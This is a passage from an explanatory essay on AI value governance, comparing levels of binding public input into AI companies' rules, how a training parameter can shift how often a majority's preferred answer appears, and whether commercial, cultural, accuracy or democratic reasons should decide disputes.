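| 3 | Makes binding decisions | When to hold a process, and about what |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever preset conditions arise | The conditions and the procedure |
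| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Nothing within the area it has handed over |

They tentatively place Anthropic's public constitution at Level 1. It could have reached Level 2 if the company had set its criteria for editing and accepting the public's statements in advance, and Level 3 if it had promised to adopt the result. OpenAI's collective alignment project also fits Level 1, since its staff could reject any proposal. Meta's Oversight Board reaches Level 4 when it rules on individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

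The two proposals complement each other, because a company could use an excellent voting rule and ignore the result, or hand all its power to an assembly that then adopted a poor rule. Only Level 5 takes the choice of rule away from the company, and even there someone has to decide who sits in the first assembly. If the three nations had seats in proportion to population, P would hold 60% of them and could vote to keep that allocation. If each nation had the same number of seats, Q and R could together vote to keep the seats equal.

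No procedure avoids this starting problem, but a company can limit the harm it does. Ovadya and colleagues note that a decision can be binding for a fixed period, such as two years, so a bad first rule doesn't have to last. They also warn against moving up the levels before the process is good enough, because the company could bind itself to a badly made decision. A company at any level can publish its rule before it collects views, which would stop it from picking whichever rule gave the answer it wanted.

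Engineers can keep some power even after an assembly has chosen the rule. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for how ideal training changes the probability of an answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β · score)

The setting β determines how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose 56% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. Standard reward training would ideally score A about 0.24 points higher than B. The model would then give A 56% of the time with β = 1, but 92% of the time with β = 10. An assembly that voted on the rule without discussing β would leave the engineers to decide whether the minority's answer appeared in 44% of conversations or in 8%.

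### Should one reason rule?

A company that can appeal to four reasons will usually find one that supports what it already wanted to do. In the three-nation case, it could defend A as democratic, or B as respectful to nations and popular with users. Outsiders could more easily hold the company to its reason if it had committed to only one.

One advantage of the commercial reason is that customers tell a company what they want every day, without anyone having to organise an assembly. Libertarians add that people are the best judges of their own interests. Ovadya and colleagues agree that users should ideally make most decisions, except on matters such as serious effects on other people, and point out that switching between systems can be hard. The main disadvantage falls on people who are not customers, like the ageing parents.

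A small people can permanently lose its language or way of life, whereas a majority that loses a vote can usually try again. Elections and markets both tend to favour large groups, so someone who cares most about irreversible losses has a strong case for putting respect for peoples first. Doing so creates inequality between persons, which reached 1,400 to 1 in the earlier example of parity, and gives community leaders more power over members who disagree with them.

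Someone who puts accuracy first cares most that bad advice harms the parents, however many people voted for it. But nobody can prove who judges moral questions best, so this approach could give power to whoever best persuades others of their expertise. Ovadya and colleagues answer a similar argument for rule by technical experts by saying that many decisions about AI depend on values, and that citizens' assemblies have handled comparably complex subjects with expert help.

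The democratic reason is the best one for settling disputes between the others, because voters can choose to consult experts, protect small cultures or leave a question to the market, and can reverse any of these decisions later. Its main drawback is that a majority could also choose an assistant that treats gay users as doing something wrong. Preventing this requires rights that no majority can remove, and those rights need a justification other than a majority vote.
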